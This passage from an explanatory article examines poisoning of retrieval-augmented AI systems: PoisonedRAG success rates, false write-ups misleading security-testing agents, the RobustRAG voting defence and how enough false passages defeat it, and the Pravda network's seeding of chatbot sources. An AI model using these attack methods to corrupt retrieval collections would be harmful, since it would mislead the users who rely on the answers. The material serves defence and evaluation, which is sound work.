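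Fang and colleagues found that more elaborate systems, which search repeatedly, hold a conversation or act as agents, were still vulnerable. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, 52% to 72% of attacks succeeded against an agent that searched step by step.

An agent may also act on what it reads. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) looks at agents that test computer systems for security flaws and consult outside write-ups. A false write-up can make such an agent pursue a dead end or abandon a promising approach. The paper notes that these sources are timely and detailed but often poorly curated. An operator who restricts the agent to well-checked sources would lose much of the recent material, which is the main reason for giving it retrieval.

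### RobustRAG and voting among passages

Normally the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can affect how it reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a false passage can spoil only the answer drawn from it, and then combines the answers.

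For a multiple-choice question, the software combines the answers by majority vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, two of them false. If the model reads each passage correctly, the true answer wins by eight votes to two. Each false passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. But if six of the ten are false, the false answer wins by six votes to four.

Genuine passages don't always agree, so the guarantee depends on the margin. Let k′ be the number of false passages. Count the votes from the genuine passages only, and write v₁ for the leading answer and v₂ for the runner-up. No attacker can change the result if

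v₁ − v₂ > k′

With two false passages and eight genuine ones that all agree, the margin is 8, so the answer is safe. If the model misreads some of the genuine passages and their votes split five to three, the margin is 2, and the attacker can force a tie by adding two votes to the runner-up.

Open questions are harder because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers each one appears in, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

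Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them false. They could prove that the answer would be right, whatever the attacker wrote in that passage, for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of open questions. These are guaranteed minimums, and the method did much better against actual attacks. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, PoisonedRAG's success rate on questions about recent news fell from 80% to 15%. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed in most of the question-answering tests, but generated biographies got somewhat worse. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

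The attack succeeded 80% of the time even though only one passage in ten was false. On Natural Questions, it succeeded against the same model 37% of the time. The effect of one false passage seems to vary a lot with the question.

The guarantee no longer holds once five of the ten passages are false, so RobustRAG can't help against an attacker who supplies nearly every retrieved passage, as in the main PoisonedRAG experiments. Xiang and colleagues consider small numbers of false passages realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. The assumption is weaker for a company's own collection, where an insider may be able to add any number of documents.

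Voting also has a drawback when only one passage contains the correct answer. If the model abstains on the other nine because they don't address the question, the correct answer wins by one vote to none. But a single false passage is enough to tie the vote, and two are enough to win it.

Voting can give the wrong answer even without an attacker. Suppose the company has raised annual leave from 25 days to 28 and updated the leave page, but nine old newsletters and staff notices still give 25. The wrong figure wins by nine votes to one. The keyword method would drop "28", because with ten answers its usual setting keeps only keywords that appear in at least two. A model that read all ten pages together might at least have detected that one was newer. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignore dates and search rankings, since an attacker can manipulate both. Their method also isn't designed for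 questions that require combining facts from several passages.

Finally, a vote among sources is only useful if the sources are independent. Ten pages that copy one press release amount to a single source, as do two tools that read the same database. When each page is counted separately, anyone who can publish the same claim many times gets many votes.

### Approved domains on the open web

When an agent searches the open web, anyone with a website can add to its collection. An operator can restrict the search tool to approved domains or block specific ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, sells AI developers a list of sites involved in foreign influence operations so they can keep those sites out of RAG.

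Approving a domain makes sense if one publisher checks everything on it, as a medicines regulator does with its drug information, but much less sense if many people write on it. On a forum, experts, jokers and people who are wrong all post under the same domain, so an agent can't use the domain to tell their pages apart. Wu and colleagues note that in 2024 Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found erroneous or satirical pages.

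False material can also move from a blocked domain to an approved one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors cited the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. An operator who approved Wikipedia and blocked every Pravda site would still let in claims from those sites.

Blocklists also fall behind as new domains appear. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes how the network added domains during 2024. It had 150 sites in March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and NewsGuard put the number above 200 that December.

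An operator can approve something smaller than a domain, such as one section of a site, a named author or a saved version of a page that somebody has read. This is more work, and it suits a hospital with a few hundred important pages better than a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network has affected chatbots, and why. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false claims, putting each claim in an innocent, a leading and a malicious form, for a total of 450 responses. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia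 Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was deliberately writing for AI systems rather than human readers. Others call this tactic "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less of it in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using the site to support the claim.

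They propose a different explanation, data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Someone who searches for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that spread it. Pravda citations appeared almost entirely in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and widely debunked claims produced hardly any. If grooming had worked, they argue, the citations should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

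The gap between 33% and 5% is smaller than it looks. The audit included leading and malicious prompts and six more chatbots, so the two figures measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the audit for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The failure to publish all the prompts is a serious problem. Whether the audit mixed up the answers is hard to judge, because it counted debunked claims separately but outsiders can't check how it sorted them without the full responses.

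Their own study is also small, as they acknowledge. Its 416 responses come from only 13 questions, and repeating a question tests a chatbot's consistency but not how it would handle other claims. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so that result may reflect one product's search more than chatbots in general.

Their evidence is good on the main point, that chatbots mostly cited these sites when there was little else to cite. But this doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, because someone has to fill the gaps in coverage, and a network that publishes on everything will fill many of them without aiming at any. Lawfare treats both the gaps and the seeding as part of the problem. NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blamed missing coverage in his commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. The network's intention matters a great deal to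 a government, but either way an operator has a question for which every retrieved page is false.

Taking a vote among the passages makes this situation worse. The Pravda network published an average of about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), so it could easily supply all ten passages.

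Removing the false pages leaves the model with no sources on the topic, so it has to abstain or answer from memory. NewsGuard addressed this by combining a filter based on its ratings of 35,000 publishers with a database of debunked claims. When a question matched a claim in the database, the model received the correction. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, the ten leading chatbots repeated the claim 20% of the time, while the system with both the filter and the database never did.

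NewsGuard was testing products it sells, with prompts about the kind of claims its database tracks, so a perfect score doesn't show how the system handles a rumour nobody has checked yet. The company also doesn't say how much each filter contributed. The result does fit the data-void explanation, though, since what was missing was a reliable page on the subject.

### Keeping a collection correct

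Most of the protection has to come from maintaining the collection, starting with controlling who can add to it. The PoisonedRAG attack is impossible without that access. An operator can hold new documents until a second person approves them, and record who added each one. That record lets the software limit how many retrieved passages come from one contributor, so that a single account can't fill all five places.

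Approving a document once isn't enough, because somebody can alter it later. Reading every edit to a large collection would take too long, but a hospital could require a pharmacist to approve any change to a number in a dosing guide.

Dates help only if the operator controls them. Whoever wrote a document could have invented the date in its text, but the date on which the operator's own system received or last reviewed the page is much harder to fake. With reliable dates, the retriever can leave out pages whose review is overdue, or rank the current leave page above the nine old notices. It also needs a record of which pages replace which, since the newest document that mentions leave may be a newsletter that repeats the old figure.

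A correction has to reach every copy of a document. A RAG system usually searches a stored set of passages and their vectors, not the original files, so the assistant can keep answering from last month's passages after someone corrects the handbook. When the software adds the new passages, it should delete the old ones and any summaries it made from them.

When a journal retracts a medical study, reviews and guidelines that relied on it may stay in the collection, just as later court decisions kept describing the overruled abortion standard. If each passage carries the identifier of the study it came from, the operator can check the collection against published lists of retractions and look up which other documents cite the study. Logging the passages behind each answer is also worthwhile, because when a dose turns out to be wrong, the hospital can find the people who received it and tell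 them.
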